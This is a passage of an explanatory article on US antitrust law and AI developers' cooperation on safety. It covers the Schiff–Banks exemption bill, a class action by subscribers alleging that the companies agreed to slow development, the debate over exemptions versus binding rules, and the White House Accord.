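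Just Security considers the act a poor fit for AI because researchers need to cooperate quickly, without formal contracts. This is true for urgent warnings, but OpenAI and Anthropic planned their 2025 tests of each other's models in advance and could presumably have given notice of them under the act. The act's more serious limit is that it excludes output restrictions. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow delays linked to a specific danger, if the process was transparent, time-limited and open to review.

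Companies once hesitated to share information about hackers because they feared antitrust liability, the same reason AI developers now give for hesitating to cooperate on safety. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Congress passed a cybersecurity act with an antitrust exemption 20 months later. Just Security concedes that the act may have changed little about what was legal, but argues that it gave companies much more certainty.

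A jailbreak might count as a cyber threat under the 2015 act, because it gets around a system's defences. A discovery that a model can help someone make a pathogen would be much harder to classify as one. The act has also needed repeated renewal. MeriTalk reported that negotiators had left its renewal out of the previous year's defence bill, and that a temporary extension was due to expire on 30 January 2026. In July 2026, the sponsors of the new AI bill still treated sharing information about cyber threats as legal under current law.

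### What the Schiff–Banks bill would protect

On 23 July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill based partly on the 2015 act. Two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, joined them. U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt cooperation on six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, copying or using AI in a way that significantly threatens national security
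- AI that substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- weak security that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that lets one of the four countries gain access

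The list leaves out many harms that people already attribute to AI, such as dangerous medical advice and chatbots that encourage suicide. Companies could still work together on those problems, but without the bill's antitrust protection.

The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance (including software, data and staff) related to a covered risk. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk. A company that receives information would have to use it only to deal with covered risks and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, it might keep a rival's warning from the staff who plan its products.

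In both cases, companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of an action to have another purpose. A delay that happened to save the companies money would probably still qualify, but one they designed partly to save money might not.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose it requires. This makes the exemption harder to abuse but weakens the protection. A judge may need to see a company's internal messages to decide what its purpose was, so the company could go through years of discovery before winning its case.

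The bill requires companies to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing before they begin a joint delay. The notice must describe the risk and the scope of the restriction, but the companies do not have to wait for a reply. The Department may use the notice only to seek an injunction. The bill keeps the notice secret from the public, so customers might never learn why a product they expected had not appeared. The bill also sets no limit on how long a delay may last. Felstead recommended a process that was transparent and time-limited, and the bill falls short on both points.

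**Injunctions.** The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they fail to prove that they qualify. The court could also stop even a sincere delay if the Attorney General showed that the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall, though the exemption should still protect the companies from damages. Chinese progress in AI can count as a covered risk, so an administration that opposed a pause could seek an injunction by arguing that the pause would let Chinese developers catch up.

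The bill does not settle which clause would cover joint action against distillation, the sponsors' main example. The clause on sharing information does not permit boycotts, and a court might consider it a boycott if three developers agreed to close the accounts of the same suspected copier. The developers could instead rely on the clause about limiting the "use" of AI, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first, and the copier could continue in the meantime.

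The exemption would also not change European law. Developers that delayed a model worldwide would still have to satisfy the EU's four conditions for restrictive agreements.

### A delay inside the bill and one outside it

Suppose three developers find that their unreleased models could substantially help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release, but the government's testers need 60. A company that gave them 60 days on its own would lose a month to its rivals. So the three agree not to release their models until the 60 days are over, and they notify the Justice Department before the delay begins. They do not discuss prices, and each can still sell its other products.

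The bill probably covers this agreement because it concerns a biological weapon, applies only to the models that pose the danger, and lasts only as long as the tests. If a subscriber sued, the companies could use the test results and the notice to prove their purpose.

Suppose the same companies also promise not to cut their subscription prices during the 60 days, and one promises to hold back a small, cheap model that has passed every safety test but would take customers from the other two. Neither promise reduces the risk from the virus, and together they are more than an insubstantial part of the agreement. A court would almost certainly refuse to protect them.

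The court might also refuse to protect the original 60-day delay, because the bill requires the "action" as a whole to have an exclusive purpose and does not explain how to separate the good parts of an agreement from the bad. The companies would then have to defend an output restriction under ordinary antitrust law, where the precedent in *Professional Engineers* would weaken their defense.

### How the talks led to a lawsuit

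In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to slow the development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least allow them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. But Altman did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

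Three days later, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines and saw no need for a waiver. The comparison fits an exchange of warnings much better than a slowdown, because airlines share records of past dangers but do not agree to postpone flights.

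On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the replies to Amodei's essay and a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

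The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object only to a private agreement, so they have to prove that one exists, which may be difficult. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour. Chief executives who publicly praise the same essay may simply share an opinion. The private talks that Lehane described could help more if the plaintiffs reach discovery and find that the companies discussed how fast to develop their models. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies did slow down, and that subscribers lost something as a result.

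The companies had not responded to requests for comment when Huamani reported on the case the day after it began. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* identifies the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. Whatever its merits, the suit shows that the fear of private litigation is realistic. Public statements were enough to prompt the suit within six days, and a promise of leniency from federal enforcers could not have prevented it.

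Even if the Schiff–Banks bill had been law, it might not have helped the companies. To use its exemption for delays, they would have needed to notify the Justice Department before the delay began. Their best defence would still have been that they had not agreed to anything.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so it is a convenient place to attach measures that might not pass alone. Schiff and Banks proposed an earlier version of their exemption in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", so it remained available but senators did not vote on it that day.

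The amendment would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The bill they introduced ten days later goes further by protecting the agreement to delay, but it is narrower in other respects. For example, it covers AI that improves itself only if this creates a "substantial" risk of one of the listed harms, while the amendment required a "reasonable" risk.

In September, Claims Journal reported, citing an unnamed person, that the senators' measure had become part of the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. The bill was still a draft that both chambers and the president would have to approve. Claims Journal saw only a slim chance of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts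 were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption.

### Exemption, guidance or binding rules?

Supporters of the bill argue that a company acting alone cannot solve these problems, because if it delays a dangerous model, it loses customers to a rival with a similar one and the public is no safer. They also point out that a statute can provide a defence against private lawsuits, which guidelines cannot stop. Just Security adds that the bill would protect small developers, which have no place in the Forum and less money for lawyers. The bill's backers include Google and several technology trade associations.

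Critics see a risk that the largest companies would use safety to protect themselves from competition. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports a speech in which Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The regulations could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson described this as his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar objection from the administration. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

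Ferguson's objection is stronger against that combination than against the Schiff–Banks bill, which would impose no new costs on a start-up. But the bill's provision for delays could still serve the companies' interests. Developers spend huge sums on each new model, partly because they expect their rivals to do the same. If they all agreed to wait, they could keep selling their existing models and postpone the expense. A company with this motive would describe the danger in the same words as one that was sincerely worried, so the burden of proof is very important.

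Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". Most of the Chamber's experts were less hostile but also opposed a formal exemption. One recalled that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition, an accusation similar to the one US enforcers made about the carmakers' joint work on pollution controls. Another feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete. The Chamber chose its experts and published their answers without names, so the survey is better evidence of which arguments antitrust specialists find persuasive than of how many hold each view.

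The dispute over delays would largely disappear if the law required them. If Congress ordered every developer to stop work on a model that failed a certain test, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring, as Felstead explains, and would not need an exemption. A company that would refuse to join a voluntary pause would have to stop too, so nobody could gain by staying out. The decision would also rest with elected officials rather than the companies that profit from it.

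Opponents of the exemption can therefore support strict regulation. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill that month, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). One of the Chamber's experts wanted rules set in advance because the major developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own. OpenAI also said it would support bipartisan legislation on catastrophic risks.

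Binding rules also have weaknesses. Congress would have to choose the test and the threshold, and developers' methods may change faster than the law. The rules would not bind foreign developers that stayed out of the US market. They would also do little to help developers warn each other, because a law can require a company to report a known flaw but cannot easily specify everything researchers might usefully share. The case for an antitrust exemption is therefore stronger for sharing information than for agreeing to delay.

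### The White House Accord

In mid-September President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected calls for regulation. But on 29 September he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

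These commitments should create little antitrust risk, because a company that hires an auditor remains free to develop and sell whatever it likes. The Accord would offer much less protection to companies that used it to justify slowing down together, because the president cannot waive the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and acquiesced.

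The Accord's value for safety will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. The companies must hire them a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so the first auditors may start work without knowing exactly what to check.
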